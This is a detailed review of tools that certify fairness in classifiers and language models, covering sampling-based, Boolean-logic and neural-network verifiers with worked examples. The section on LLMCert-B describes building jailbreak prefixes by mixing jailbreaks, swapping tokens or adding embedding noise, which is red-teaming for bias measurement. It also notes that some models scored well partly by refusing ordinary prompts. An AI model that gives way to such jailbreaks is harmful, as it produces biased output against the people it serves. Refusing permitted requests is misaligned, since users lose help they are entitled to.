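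The verdict was "unfair". The network recognised the non-American dogs at only about 0.59 times the rate for the American ones, so it would pass only with a tolerance of about 0.41 or more. To test the tool near that point, Bastani and colleagues varied the tolerance from 0.35 to 0.45, with an error probability of 10⁻⁵. At 0.40 the tool took 84 hours to find the network unfair. At 0.41 it had no answer when they stopped it after 96 hours. At 0.42 and above it found the network fair. The earlier verdict took only ten minutes because 0.59 is so far below 0.85.

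The error probability of 10⁻¹⁰ covers only sampling error, not differences between the simulated population and the real one, which could be large in this test. All 28,000 sketches were generated, and if the network that imitates non-American sketches produces less recognisable dogs, the ratio falls even if the classifier treats real sketches from every country alike. VeriFair would then report, with the same error probability, that the classifier is unfair to these generated sketches. More samples would not correct this, because they would come from the same generator. Bastani and colleagues mention that the tool could run on real people as they arrive, which would remove the need for a generator but would mean using the classifier before anyone had verified it.

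### Bias certificates for language models

Researchers also use sampling to certify language models, the programs behind chatbots. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, argue that exact methods lose too much precision on models this large and need access to their internals, which companies often don't give. They also assume that any model will give a biased answer to some prompt, so a proof covering every prompt would fail. They therefore ask how often a model's answers are biased when prompts are drawn from a stated distribution.

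Their tool, LLMCert-B, works with sets of prompts that differ only in the group they mention. One prompt might ask the model to complete a sentence about a male engineer, and the other the same sentence about a female engineer. The tool adds the same random prefix to both prompts and collects the two answers. A second program, the bias detector, classifies the pair of answers as biased or unbiased. After 50 prefixes, a standard formula, the Clopper-Pearson interval, gives a range for the probability of an unbiased pair, with 95% confidence. Because the tool always stops at 50, it doesn't need an adaptive bound.

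The prefixes come from one of three distributions:

- 100 tokens chosen at random, which usually form nonsense
- a known jailbreak (a text designed to make a model ignore its safety training), mixed at random with instructions from another jailbreak and with about 1% of its tokens replaced
- the same jailbreak with random noise added to its numerical representation inside the model, which is possible only if the tester has the model itself.

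Each certificate therefore covers one set of prompts and one distribution of prefixes. The table gives ranges averaged over 250 sentences about men and women in various professions, from the public dataset BOLD. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and their developers have since replaced them.

| Model | Unbiased without a prefix | Range with random tokens | Range with mixed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
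| Mistral 7B | 100% | 0.92 to 1.0 | 0.22 to 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 0.92 to 1.0 | 0.44 to 0.67 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 0.92 to 1.0 | 0.60 to 0.83 |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 0.92 to 1.0 | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 0.93 to 1.0 | 0.92 to 1.0 |

The GPT-4 figures show the advantage of testing a distribution of prefixes. With the original jailbreak as the prefix, 99.9% of GPT-4's answers were unbiased, so a test of that text alone would have found almost no bias. Random variations of the jailbreak led to noticeably more biased answers.

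But the jailbreaks don't represent ordinary use, such as asking for help with a reference letter. Chaudhary and colleagues edited the main one to encourage biased answers, so the last column measures how well a model resists an instruction to be biased. Developers can instead supply prompts from their own applications, and a certificate based on those would be more informative about how the model responds to their users.

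Even the best result, with all 50 pairs unbiased, gives a range of only 0.93 to 1.0. A model that gives a biased pair of answers one time in 20 has about an 8% chance of producing 50 unbiased pairs, so 50 pairs are too few to reliably distinguish it from a model that never does. About a dozen of the 250 certificates may also be wrong, since each has up to a 5% chance of error.

### The bias detector

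The interval accounts for the random choice of prefixes, but not for mistakes by the bias detector. Chaudhary and colleagues compared their detector for the profession sentences with the majority opinion of three human annotators on 490 pairs of answers. It agreed with them 76% of the time. When it reported bias, the annotators agreed in 93% of cases, but it missed half of the pairs they considered biased. If it made mistakes at these rates everywhere, the true share of biased pairs would be almost twice the share it reports. Chaudhary and colleagues accept that their ranges are probably too favourable to the models. They also suggest that combining many observations smooths out the detector's errors, but this works only for random errors and would not correct a detector that consistently misses half of the biased pairs.

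The detector also counts a refusal as unbiased if the model refuses both prompts. Several models, including Claude and Llama, got some of their good results by declining to answer.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) deals with certification by imperfect judges. Its certificates hold relative to a human-labeled calibration set, so any bias in the annotators' labels carries over to the certificate, a limitation noted in the paper's ethics statement.

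Another problem, according to *Compared to What?* (2026), is that tests with paired prompts tacitly assume that the group mentioned in the prompt caused the difference between two answers. But a language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same prompt differently each time, and changing the input can also alter an answer for reasons other than the group. The paper proposes baselines to separate these effects from the effect of the group. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) argues that many bias tests, including BOLD, use simple prompts built around controversial statements and may mistake an answer that acknowledges bias for one that shows it. It proposes generating realistic, open-ended questions instead.

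### Newer certificates and their use

A certificate depends so heavily on the choice of prompts that it is hard to interpret without knowing exactly how the tester drew them. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) introduce a programming language for specifying this. A short program defines which prompts are possible, how likely each one is, and what counts as a good answer. The system then draws independent samples and computes the range. They used the language to rewrite the test for gender bias, with 1,000 samples instead of 50. If every pair were unbiased, the larger sample would raise the lower end of the range from 0.93 to 0.996.

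*Lumos* also includes an experiment on privacy rather than bias, which shows how much a certificate can depend on how a model generates its answers. When Chaudhary and colleagues sampled one answer per prompt with the usual settings, the probability that the model Qwen-3 4B kept an email address private was between 0.94 and 0.99. When they instead used a tool that bounds the probability over all the answers the model could generate to each prompt, the average range fell to between 0.52 and 0.76.

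Other researchers try to build the guarantee into the model's output. *COFT* (2026) adjusts each token as the model generates it, to limit how much the choice depends on a protected attribute. Its guarantee holds only if new prompts resemble those used for calibration, and the paper warns users not to mistake it for immunity from bias. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) concerns language models that score or assess things, and aims to make any sufficiently large bias indistinguishable from noise. The paper suggests that such a model could help decide whether someone is suitable for a loan.

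For a decision like that, the certificates from LLMCert-B would not be enough, because they concern the wording of answers and do not bound a selection rate. VeriFair's method could in principle bound that rate, since it only has to submit applications and record each yes-or-no decision. Submitting tens of thousands of applications would be affordable. It would be harder to write a population model that produces realistic applications, with all the ways names, careers and writing styles vary between groups.

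Developers have made some use of certification, though apparently not for bias. *Lumos* cites Amazon's 2025 technical report on the Nova 2 models as evidence that industry has adopted the approach, but the certification framework in that report concerns catastrophic risks in long conversations. The report also cites BOLD, but only as an ordinary benchmark, without a certificate.

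## Proofs by Boolean logic for many groups at once: Justicia

FairSquare and VeriFair compare one protected group with another, such as women with men. A classifier can pass such a test for each attribute separately and still treat people with some combination of attributes badly. Suppose young men, young women, older men and older women each make up a quarter of the applicants, and an employer selects all the young men and all the older women. The selection rate is 50% for each sex and each age group, but the employer refuses every young woman. Researchers call groups that combine several attributes intersectional, and there can be many of them, since five ethnic categories, two sexes and four age bands make 40.

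Justicia, which Ghosh and colleagues presented in February 2021, can verify fairness across such groups. It turns the classifier into a Boolean formula, a statement made of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not". It then gives each feature a probability of being true and asks a solver how likely the whole formula is to be true. That probability is the selection rate. (The paper calls it "positive predictive value", a name that usually refers to the quantity compared in predictive parity.)

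### The insurance tree, worked by hand

The decision tree for health insurance, which selects far more people under 40 than over 40 without using age, is small enough to verify on paper. It measures fitness and income on a scale from 0 to 1. Applicants with a fitness of at least 0.61 need an income of at least 0.29, and everyone else needs an income of at least 0.69. Three variables describe the tests:

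- F: fitness is at least 0.61
- I: income is at least 0.29
- J: income is at least 0.69.

An applicant gets insurance when this formula is true:

(not F or I) and (F or J).

The first bracket is false only for fit people with an income below 0.29, and the second only for less fit people with an income below 0.69. Nobody can be both fit and unfit, so the probabilities of the two routes to insurance add up:

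selection rate = Pr(F) · Pr(I) + (1 − Pr(F)) · Pr(J).

| Probabilities taken from | Pr(F) | Pr(I) | Pr(J) | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.381 + 0.053 = 0.43 |
| People of 40 and over | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.010 + 0.178 = 0.19 |
| People under 40 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.722 + 0.002 = 0.72 |

The paper gives the second rate as 0.18, apparently because it drops the third decimal of 0.188. The impact ratio is 0.26.

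If the verifier used the same overall probabilities for both age groups, each would have a selection rate of 0.43 and the tree would look perfectly fair. Age affects the decision only through fitness and income, and the overall probabilities don't show how these vary with age. For example, 82% of the younger people pass the fitness test, compared with only 1% of the older people.

### Choosing the group before chance decides the rest

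An ordinary satisfiability solver looks for values that make a formula true. Justicia uses a solver for *stochastic* satisfiability, a problem Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1985 to model games against nature. In this problem, the solver chooses the values of some variables and the others are random. In Justicia's main search, the solver chooses the protected attributes and the remaining features are random.

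The solver works through the variables one at a time. For a random variable, it averages the results for the variable's two values, weighted by their probabilities. For a variable it can choose, it takes the higher of the two results. The protected attributes must come first, because otherwise the solver could pick a different group for each combination of features. The final value is the selection rate of the most favoured group. To find the selection rate of the least favoured group, Justicia negates the formula, finds the highest refusal rate of any group, and subtracts it from 1.

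Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this by changing the insurance rule so that fit men no longer have to meet any income requirement:

(not F or I or male) and (F or J).

With the overall probabilities, the selection rate is 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.09 = 0.46 for men and stays at 0.43 for women, so the impact ratio is 0.94. The paper describes both the most and the least favoured group as under 40, but age does not appear in the formula, so that part of the label is arbitrary.

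The solver does not have to calculate the selection rate for every combination of attributes. In this formula, being male removes a condition and adds none, so men cannot have a lower selection rate than women, whatever the other probabilities are. With more attributes, one such comparison can rule out many combinations.

However, this shortcut works only if the features have the same probabilities in every group. The fast search therefore detects disparities caused by the classifier's direct use of a protected attribute, but it misses those caused by proxies. For the original insurance tree, it would return 0.43 for everyone. Justicia can also use separate probabilities for each group, as in the last two rows of the table, but then its running time grows about as fast as if it listed all the groups. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the fast search and the full list give the same answer, but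 they assume that the probabilities do not vary between groups. They list solvers that can handle conditional probabilities as future work.

This may not matter much in practice yet, because listing all 40 groups took only a few seconds in their tests on the census data. But each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups, so 20 such attributes would produce more than a million.

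### Running times and results

The authors compared the three verifiers on decision trees and on logistic regression, a linear classifier. The data covered firefighters' promotion exams (Ricci), passengers on the Titanic, criminal reoffending (COMPAS) and census incomes (Adult). The table gives running times in seconds, with a limit of 900.

| Data and classifier | Justicia | FairSquare | VeriFair |
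|---|---|---|---|
| Ricci, tree | 0.1 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Ricci, logistic regression | 0.2 | timed out | 2.2 |
| Titanic, tree | 0.1 | 16.0 | 1.2 |
| Titanic, logistic regression | 0.9 | timed out | 0.8 |
| COMPAS, tree | 0.1 | 36.9 | 15.9 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.2 | timed out | 11.3 |
| Adult, tree | 0.2 | timed out | 295.6 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 1.0 | timed out | 61.1 |

Justicia was the fastest in seven of the eight tests, and its formulas seem to be easy for solvers in general. *DPER* (2022), which introduces a newer solver, considered 941 of them as test problems. Only 212 were of the type in which choices come before chance, and each of those took less than a second to solve, so the paper used harder problems instead.

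The accuracy comparison is less convincing. On the insurance tree, Justicia returned an impact ratio of 0.25, close to the exact value, while FairSquare and VeriFair both returned 0.99. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the older tools cannot detect the disparity. But a ratio near 1 is correct for a population in which fitness and income do not depend on age, and both tools can also analyze populations in which fitness and income do depend on it. The 0.99 therefore probably comes from the population model used with the two tools, which the paper does not describe.

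AI Fairness 360, a toolkit that measures fairness by counting decisions in a sample, gave the same answer as Justicia on this tree. Its results depended more on sample size, with a standard deviation 10 to 100 times as large as Justicia's. But Justicia also relies on a sample, because Ghosh and colleagues estimated the feature probabilities from test data. A stable result can also be wrong, because if two features are related, multiplying their separate probabilities gives nearly the same wrong answer for every sample.

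In the experiment with intersectional groups, which used the census data, the impact ratio between the least and most favoured of five ethnic groups was about 0.9. It fell to about 0.3 when Ghosh and colleagues also divided people by sex and age, which made 40 groups. They interpret this as evidence that people who belong to two marginalised groups suffer more discrimination. The size of the drop supports this interpretation, but some drop is almost inevitable because a group's selection rate is an average over its subgroups, so dividing the group cannot raise the lowest rate or reduce the highest. Some of the 40 groups may also be too small for their estimated rates to be reliable.

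Justicia was also used to test two methods of correcting biased training data. One, reweighing, gives some training cases more influence than others. On the census data, it raised the impact ratio between ethnic groups from 0.23 to 0.85 for logistic regression but lowered it from 0.82 to 0.60 for a decision tree. On a German credit dataset, reweighing cut the difference between age groups' selection rates from 0.45 to 0.03, but the impact ratio stayed at 0.00. Those figures suggest that the corrected classifier selected hardly anyone of any age.

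### The finite-sample bound

Because the feature probabilities come from a sample, the authors also derive a bound on the resulting error. With n protected attributes and m other features, the number of people needed grows in proportion to

(n + ln(1/δ)) · ln m / ln ε₀.

With that many people, the estimated selection rate is at most ε₀ times the true rate, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number required grows slowly, since doubling the number of ordinary features adds little to ln m. But the formula leaves out a constant factor, so a user can't use it to calculate how many people are enough.

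The bound also limits only how far a rate can be overestimated, not how far it can be underestimated. Ghosh and colleagues use it to derive limits on the impact ratio and on the difference between rates, but these limits don't follow from a one-sided bound. Suppose two groups both have a true rate of 0.5, and ε₀ is 1.1. Estimates of 0.55 and 0.40 both satisfy the bound, but they differ by 0.15 even though the true rates are equal. A guarantee for the ratio would need a bound in both directions, like the margins in VeriFair.

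### Features cut into pieces

Justicia accepts only true-or-false variables. A decision tree can be converted to this form without loss of accuracy, because each test becomes one variable. For a linear classifier, Justicia divides each continuous feature into intervals and replaces every value with the mean of its interval. It also rounds the classifier's weights to whole numbers, and it can ignore features with small weights to keep the formula short. The certificate applies to the rounded classifier, which may classify people close to the cut-off differently from the original. Justicia does not handle neural networks, for which Vidal and Ferry point to the later method of Boetius and colleagues.

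Justicia also treats the variables as independent within each group unless the user adds constraints. This assumption is wrong for variables that come from the same feature, such as two income thresholds. If 60% of a group earn more than $20,000 and 40% earn more than $30,000, then 20% earn an amount in between. Multiplying the 60% above the lower threshold by the 60% not above the higher one gives 36% instead. A constraint that everyone above the higher threshold is also above the lower one corrects this. The insurance tree gives the right answer without the constraint because no applicant goes through both income tests. Relations between different features, such as a tendency for people with more education to earn more, are harder to express as constraints.

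### Related features and the 2022 verifier

A year later, Ghosh, Basu and Meel's *Algorithmic Fairness Verification with Graphical Models* replaced the assumption of independence with a Bayesian network, like the one in the second FairSquare population model. Their verifier, FVGM, learns the network from data and handles only linear classifiers.

The paper's worked example labels its features with letters, but it could describe a lender's points system. Applicants get one point for belonging to a favoured group, one for owning a home and one for a steady job, and lose one for a recent late payment. They need two points for a loan. Overall, 40% own a home, 50% have a steady job and 30% have paid late.

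A member of the favoured group needs one more point to get the loan. If these features are independent, members who own a home get it with probability 0.85 and those who don't with probability 0.35, so the group's overall probability is 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.55. Anyone outside the group needs a home, a steady job and no late payment, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.14.

The first two rows of the table are from the paper. The third is an added case in which 80% of home owners and 30% of other people have a steady job, which keeps the overall share at 50%.

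| Population model | Favoured group | Everyone else | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features independent | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Favoured group more likely to own a home (60% against 30%) | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Home owners more likely to have a steady job | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.45 |

Justicia could already handle the second row by using separate probabilities for each group. The third row needs a relation between two ordinary features, which the network adds. Such a relation can raise or lower the ratio, so assuming independence may make a classifier look more or less fair than it is.

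FVGM avoids checking every combination of features by tracking how many points an applicant still needs. Someone with a home but no steady job needs as many points as someone with a steady job but no home, so one calculation covers both. This saving applies only to features outside the network. Two applicants who need the same number of points but differ on features in the network may have different chances of getting them, so the verifier has to treat them separately. Each yes-or-no variable in the network can therefore double the work.

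In a test on 100 linear classifiers trained on five datasets, again with a limit of 900 seconds, FVGM solved all of them and VeriFair more than 90. Justicia timed out on about 20, and FairSquare solved at most five. So Justicia's advantage over VeriFair in the 2021 tests did not carry over to this larger set of linear classifiers, whose formulas can become very long.

They also generated artificial data for which they could calculate the exact impact ratio. For support vector machines with five features, the average ratio was 0.089. FVGM's average estimate was 0.094, and the other verifiers' estimates were all at least 0.233. But in these data the ordinary features were independent of one another within each group. The test therefore shows the benefit of modelling how features depend on the protected attribute, but gives little evidence of how well the network captures relations between the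 ordinary features.

FVGM can also trace which features contribute to a disparity. It replaces one feature's distribution with a uniform one and recalculates each group's rate. In the reoffending data, the classifier predicted that 61% of men and 46% of women would reoffend. Age influenced the predictions for men more than those for women. Ghosh has published the code for both verifiers as a Python library.

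### Probabilistic circuits and missing information

All these methods assume that the classifier knows every feature it uses. In practice, an applicant may leave some questions unanswered, and a classifier that seems fair with complete information may not be fair without it. Selvam, Van den Broeck and Choi (2022), in *Certifying Fairness of Probabilistic Circuits*, look for cases where a person's chances change a lot merely because they disclose a protected attribute. They call such a case a discrimination pattern:

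| Pr(D = 1 | x, y) − Pr(D = 1 | y) | > δ.

Here y is the information the model already has about a person, x is one or more protected attributes that the person then discloses, and δ is the largest acceptable change. If y is empty, the condition compares a group's selection rate with the overall rate, much as demographic parity does. If x and y together cover all the features, the condition is closer to a test of individual fairness. Since x can include several attributes, the definition also covers intersectional groups.

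A probabilistic circuit is a network of additions and multiplications that represents the joint distribution of the features and the decision. One pass through the network calculates the probability of a favourable decision from whatever features are known. The circuit therefore serves as both the classifier and the population model.

The verifier starts with no information and adds one feature at a time. At each step, it calculates an upper limit on the change that disclosure could cause after adding any combination of the remaining features. If the limit is below δ, it skips all those combinations. If the search ends without finding a pattern, the circuit has none, and the verifier certifies it as fair at that threshold.

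Selvam and colleagues trained circuits on the original reoffending data and on a version that a repair method had altered to reduce disparities.

| Degree of repair | Difference in selection rates | Patterns with a change above 0.05 | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.183 | 3,866 | 0.372 |
| 0.9 | 0.016 | 488 | 0.112 |
| 0.95 | 0.019 | 659 | 0.225 |
| 1 (full) | 0.022 | 578 | 0.123 |

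All three repaired models satisfied equalized odds exactly and came close to demographic parity, so a verifier with a small tolerance would pass them under either definition. But each model had hundreds of patterns, and in one case disclosure changed the probability by more than 0.2. The model with a repair of 0.9 would receive a certificate at a threshold of 0.12 but not at 0.1.

A list of hundreds of patterns is hard to use, and some of them may affect very few people. Selvam and colleagues therefore also rank patterns by how common they are and look for small ones that account for many others. In another model trained on the reoffending data, 1,164 patterns exceeded 0.1. One pattern, the disclosure that a person with a low-to-medium supervision level is not married, accounted for 512 of them, because the change stayed above 0.1 whatever other information the model received about that person.

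The exact search is practical only for a small number of features. On the reoffending data, which has seven features, it found the strongest pattern in 24 seconds, while checking every combination took 40 seconds. On the census data, which has 13, it did not find the strongest pattern within ten minutes. In the same time, a random search found a stronger pattern than the exact search did, and about three times as many patterns above 0.05, but it cannot certify that a model has none.

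## The view that fairness should be proved for every individual

Unlike FairSquare, VeriFair and Justicia, a proof of individual fairness needs no population model, because it shows that any two people get the same decision if they differ only in a protected attribute, or only slightly in other respects.

The idea goes back to *Fairness Through Awareness*, in which Cynthia Dwork and four colleagues argued that equal selection rates are too weak a protection. An employer could deliberately pick weak minority candidates, for example, and later cite their poor results against the group. The researchers proposed individual fairness instead, which needs a similarity measure designed for each task. They took that measure as given and suggested that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might propose it.

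Most verifiers use only the narrowest measure, which amounts to an attribute-swap test. The test checks whether changing only one attribute in a person's record, such as their sex, changes the decision.

### The case for comparing pairs of people

Biswas and Rajan (2022) point out in *Fairify* that a group test can miss discrimination that affects two groups equally. The employer who selects only young men and older women would pass a group test on sex, but an attribute-swap test would find a violation in every record.

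Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues note in *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (2022) that representative test data on minorities may be hard to collect. A proof that covers every possible input avoids this problem.

Counterexamples are useful within a company too. Biswas and Rajan quote a developer who said that a hundred examples of a problem would make it much easier to persuade colleagues to fix it.

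### Two copies of the network

Their tool, Fairify, looks for a violating pair by giving two records, x and x′, to two identical copies of a neural network. Each copy returns a score, y or y′, and a positive score means a favourable decision. An SMT solver, the kind of program that FairSquare uses to find its boxes, then searches for values that meet four conditions:

- every feature lies within its permitted range
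- x and x′ match in every unprotected feature
- x and x′ differ in the protected attribute
- one score is positive and the other negative.

If the solver finds such values, they are a counterexample. If it proves that none exist, the network is individually fair over the whole range of inputs.

Engineers already had fast tools for proving that a network is robust, meaning that small changes to a given input do not alter its output. These tools do not transfer easily to fairness because, as *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) explains, a robustness verifier starts from one input. To cover everybody at once, it would have to prove that the network makes the same decision for all inputs, and such a network would be useless.

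The search is slow because each hidden unit outputs either zero or a weighted sum, and the solver may have to consider both cases. With n units there can be 2ⁿ combinations. Biswas and Rajan first ran the solver without help on 25 networks, allowing 30 hours for each, and it reached a verdict on one.

### Bounds and splitting

A method that needs less computation, like the one Boetius and colleagues use for group fairness, calculates a range for each unit, layer by layer. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to follow by hand. The network has a protected attribute a, between 0 and 8, and another feature b, between −1 and 1. Its two hidden units compute a + 6b and a − 6b and replace negative results with zero. The score is 1 minus a tenth of the sum of their outputs.

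1. Both a + 6b and a − 6b lie between −6 and 14.
2. After replacing negative values with zero, each unit lies between 0 and 14.
3. The score therefore lies between 1 − 0.1 × 28 = −1.8 and 1.

This range includes both signs, so it does not show whether the network violates the definition. It is also wider than necessary. The first unit reaches 14 only when b is 1 and the second only when b is −1, so they cannot both reach it at once, and the lowest score the network can produce is −0.6. The network does violate the definition, because with b at 0, the score is 0.2 when a is 4 and −0.6 when a is 8.

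Splitting the inputs into smaller regions makes the ranges tighter. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a hiring network that uses an interview score from 1 to 5, sex, and 0 to 5 years of experience, which gives 30 pairs of a man and a woman who are otherwise identical. The ranges for all men and all women at once are inconclusive, but those for interview scores of 4 and 5 show that both sexes get the same decision, which settles 12 pairs. A further split settles the 6 pairs with a score of 3. The remaining region contains a real violation, because the network hires a woman with a score of 1 and three years of experience but rejects the matching man. The network therefore cannot be certified as fair for every input, but the verifier can report that at least 60% of the pairs receive equal treatment.

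### Fairify's results on 25 networks

Fairify combines both techniques with the solver. It divides the inputs into regions in advance and takes these steps for each one:

1. Use bounds to find hidden units that always output zero in that region, and remove them.
2. Ask the solver to prove that further units always output zero, one at a time, and remove those too.
3. Search for a violating pair in the smaller network, for up to 100 seconds.
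4. If there is no verdict, remove units that merely stayed at zero in 1,000 simulated inputs and appear unimportant, and search for another 100 seconds.

The first two removals do not change any decision in the region, but the last one might. A proof that relies on the last removal applies only to the smaller network, which Biswas and Rajan suggest developers deploy instead of the original. Because the removals differ between regions, the software would have to switch between many versions of the network. Fairify needed the last removal for only about 3% of its verdicts.

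The 25 networks came from earlier research and from Kaggle, a website where data scientists share their work. Each has 10 to 318 units and predicts whether a bank's client will accept a savings product, whether a borrower is a good credit risk, or whether a person earns more than $50,000. Fairify had a limit of 30 minutes per network. The table shows seven of the networks, with age as the protected attribute for the bank data, sex for the credit data and race for the income data.

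| Network | Units | Regions | Share settled | Regions proved fair | Regions with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, BM6 | 35 | 510 | 100% | 354 | 156 |
| Bank, BM3 | 117 | 510 | 26% | 108 | 27 |
| Credit, GC3 | 23 | 201 | 100% | 6 | 195 |
| Credit, GC4 | 24 | 201 | 100% | 199 | 2 |
| Income, AC9 | 12 | 16,000 | 4.6% | 342 | 399 |
| Income, AC3 | 71 | 16,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 16 |
| Income, AC4 | 221 | 16,000 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

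Fairify found a violation in 19 of the 25 networks. For the other six, with an hour each and smaller regions, it found violations in three and left three undecided. It certified no network as a whole. It settled every region for only three networks, and for 11 of the 12 income networks it settled less than 1% of the regions.

The verdict "unfair" covers very different cases: GC3 has violations in nearly every region, and GC4 in only two. GC4 may have so few because it barely separates good risks from bad, since its accuracy is 71% on data in which 70% of borrowers are good risks. A network that approved everyone would be almost as accurate and have no violations.

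Later tools are faster. FairQuant calculates bounds for the two groups side by side and splits a region only if the result there is still undecided. According to Kim and colleagues, it often finishes in seconds on networks for which Fairify certifies little or nothing in 30 minutes. For decision trees and forests, which combine the votes of many trees, a program by Calzavara and colleagues lists readable conditions under which the classifier is fair. For example, a condition might be that any two customers who earn more than $4,000 a month and differ only in gender get the same answer to a loan request. The program finds short conditions first, so a user can stop it early and still rely on those it has found.

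### Clusters of violations

A pair of records shows that a protected attribute can change a decision, but not how much the attribute matters. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) measures this by dividing the network's score, which runs from 0 to 1, into 20 bands. The method takes one person's record, tries all possible values of the protected attributes, and counts how many bands the scores fall into. If every score falls into one band, the attributes hardly matter for that person, while scores in all 20 bands mean that changing the attributes could give the person almost any score.

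Their tool, HyFair, first uses an optimisation program to find a pair of matching records with very different scores, then searches at random for worse cases. It found more violations than Fairify in 17 of the 20 Fairify networks tested. On the income network AC1, HyFair found an average of 23 violations per run and took half a second to find the first, while Fairify found an average of 1.4 and took 82 seconds.

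The worst cases occupied between 16 and 20 bands in the income networks and between 6 and 9 in the bank networks. They were also rare. In the income network AC2, a four-hour search found about 2,245 violations, and fewer than four of them reached the maximum of 19 bands. A developer who looked at a few dozen violations would probably miss them.

Retraining the networks on the violations had mixed results. For AC2, the number of violations fell from 2,245 to 1,244, but the worst case rose from 19 bands to 20. For AC8, both increased. Keeping the original network and adding rules that stop it from giving an answer in the most affected regions usually worked better. For AC12, this reduced the violations from 1,662 to about 7. An organisation would then need another way to decide the unanswered cases.

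HyFair's certificates are less convincing than its counterexamples. Akash and colleagues report certifying the bank networks BM4 and BM7, but their comparison shows that Fairify found violations in both. HyFair ignores score differences of up to 0.05, but this cannot explain the result for BM7, where the scores in Fairify's worst cases fell into about five bands. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that their certification depends on a time limit and on where the search starts, so it may not guarantee fairness in general.

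### Training a network to be fair

Verifiers can rarely certify a trained network, so Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, start with one that is already fair and try to keep it fair during training. An untrained network with weights close to zero is easy to certify because its inputs hardly affect its output. Fairify certified their starting networks for all six datasets in 2 to 38 minutes.

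Their training method borrows randomised response, a survey technique in which people sometimes answer a sensitive question at random so that nobody can be sure which answers are true. At each training step, the program sometimes replaces a person's protected attribute with another value, at a rate calculated to make the attribute's influence on the weights cancel out on average.

After this training, changing the protected attribute did not alter the prediction for anyone in the test data. After ordinary training on law school records, changing a student's sex changed the prediction of whether they would pass the bar exam in 74% of test cases. Average accuracy was 80.2%, compared with 80.8% for ordinary training. The largest loss was on the reoffending data, where accuracy fell from 72.5% to 67.8%. Training took about 2% longer.

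The guarantee is weaker than the title suggests, because the central theorem states only that an update preserves fairness in expectation. A particular update may still introduce a small dependence on the protected attribute. Larger samples make this less likely but don't rule it out. Zhang and Sun used Fairify only on the starting networks and checked the trained ones on test data. They also did not compare their method with the simplest alternative, training a network without the protected attribute. Such a network would pass the attribute-swap test automatically.

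### Repairing a network

Ma and colleagues start from a trained network and change it as little as possible. Their method, ProF, takes 100 people from the training data. It first adjusts the earlier layers to bring the internal values for similar people closer together. Then it calculates the smallest change to the last layer that provably gives each of the 100 people the same decision as everyone similar to them.

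Tighter bounds let the repair preserve more of what the network has learned. In the small network with inputs a and b, the last layer multiplies the sum of the hidden units by 0.1. With the simple bounds, the sum could be as high as 28, so the repair must reduce the multiplier to 0.036 to keep every score from falling below zero. ProF tracks how the units depend on the inputs, which lowers the limit on the sum to 19.6 and allows a multiplier of 0.051. The true maximum is 16, which would allow a multiplier of 0.0625.

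In tests on nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute, 9% of the chosen people had a similar person who received a different decision before ProF repaired the network. After the repair none did, a result that is proved. Across the full datasets, the share fell from 10.6% to 0.4%, compared with 3.0% for the best earlier method. Average accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points. The improvement for people outside the 100 neighbourhoods was measured, not proved, and four testing tools could still find violations in the repaired networks, though only 5% to 16% as many as before.

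### The objection from proxies

Boetius and colleagues consider the attribute-swap test too easy to pass because it cannot detect proxies. FairSquare's original hiring rule passes even though it selects minority applicants at about half the majority's rate, so a certificate for it would be correct but would not help the applicants the rule rejects.

The rule would fail a test that also allows small differences in other features. A majority applicant with 18 years of experience and a degree from the 20th-ranked college gets the job, but a minority applicant with the same experience and a degree from the 25th-ranked college does not. If five places in the ranking count as a small difference, this is a violation. But almost any rule with a cut-off would fail this test, even if the two groups had identical qualifications. When Biswas and Rajan relaxed the matching in two ways, Fairify found violations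 in 21 of the 25 networks under one and 22 under the other, and certified none.

Causal definitions address the objection more directly. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same decision as a member of another group, after also changing everything that group membership would have affected. Kim and colleagues describe the attribute-swap test as a non-probabilistic form of this definition, but the two agree only if the attribute affects nothing else in the record. In FairSquare's population program, minority membership adds 5 to an applicant's college rank. If that is a causal effect, changing an applicant's ethnicity also changes the rank, and about one applicant in ten would receive a different decision. The hiring rule then fails, as it should according to the objection.

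This reply needs a causal model, which requires stronger assumptions than a population model. Someone has to decide whether ethnicity affects college rank or whether both depend on something else, such as where a person grew up, and data on who attends which college may fit either explanation. The choice also determines which influences count as unfair. VeriFair's causal test, for instance, allowed sex to affect the decision through education.

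### Choosing the measure of similarity

Someone must choose a measure of similarity before a verifier can run. Ma and colleagues chose their own: in one test, two people are similar if their weekly working hours differ by at most one hour, and in another, if their loan amounts lie within the same range of 100.

The choice of tolerances affects the results. In the bank data, changing a client's age altered the original network's prediction for 1.1% of the records. When the test also allowed the "duration" feature to differ by one unit, the share rose to 3.6%. A company that could set its own tolerances would have a reason to keep them narrow, so a public body would probably have to set them, as Dwork and colleagues suggested.

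Another proposal is to let a program learn what makes people alike. Zhang and Sun compare their method with LCIFR, which trains one network to place similar people close together in an internal representation and then certifies that a second network treats nearby points alike. But LCIFR still needs a rule that defines similar people, and its guarantee covers only points near particular individuals. In the law school test, changing a student's sex still altered the prediction in 49% of cases.

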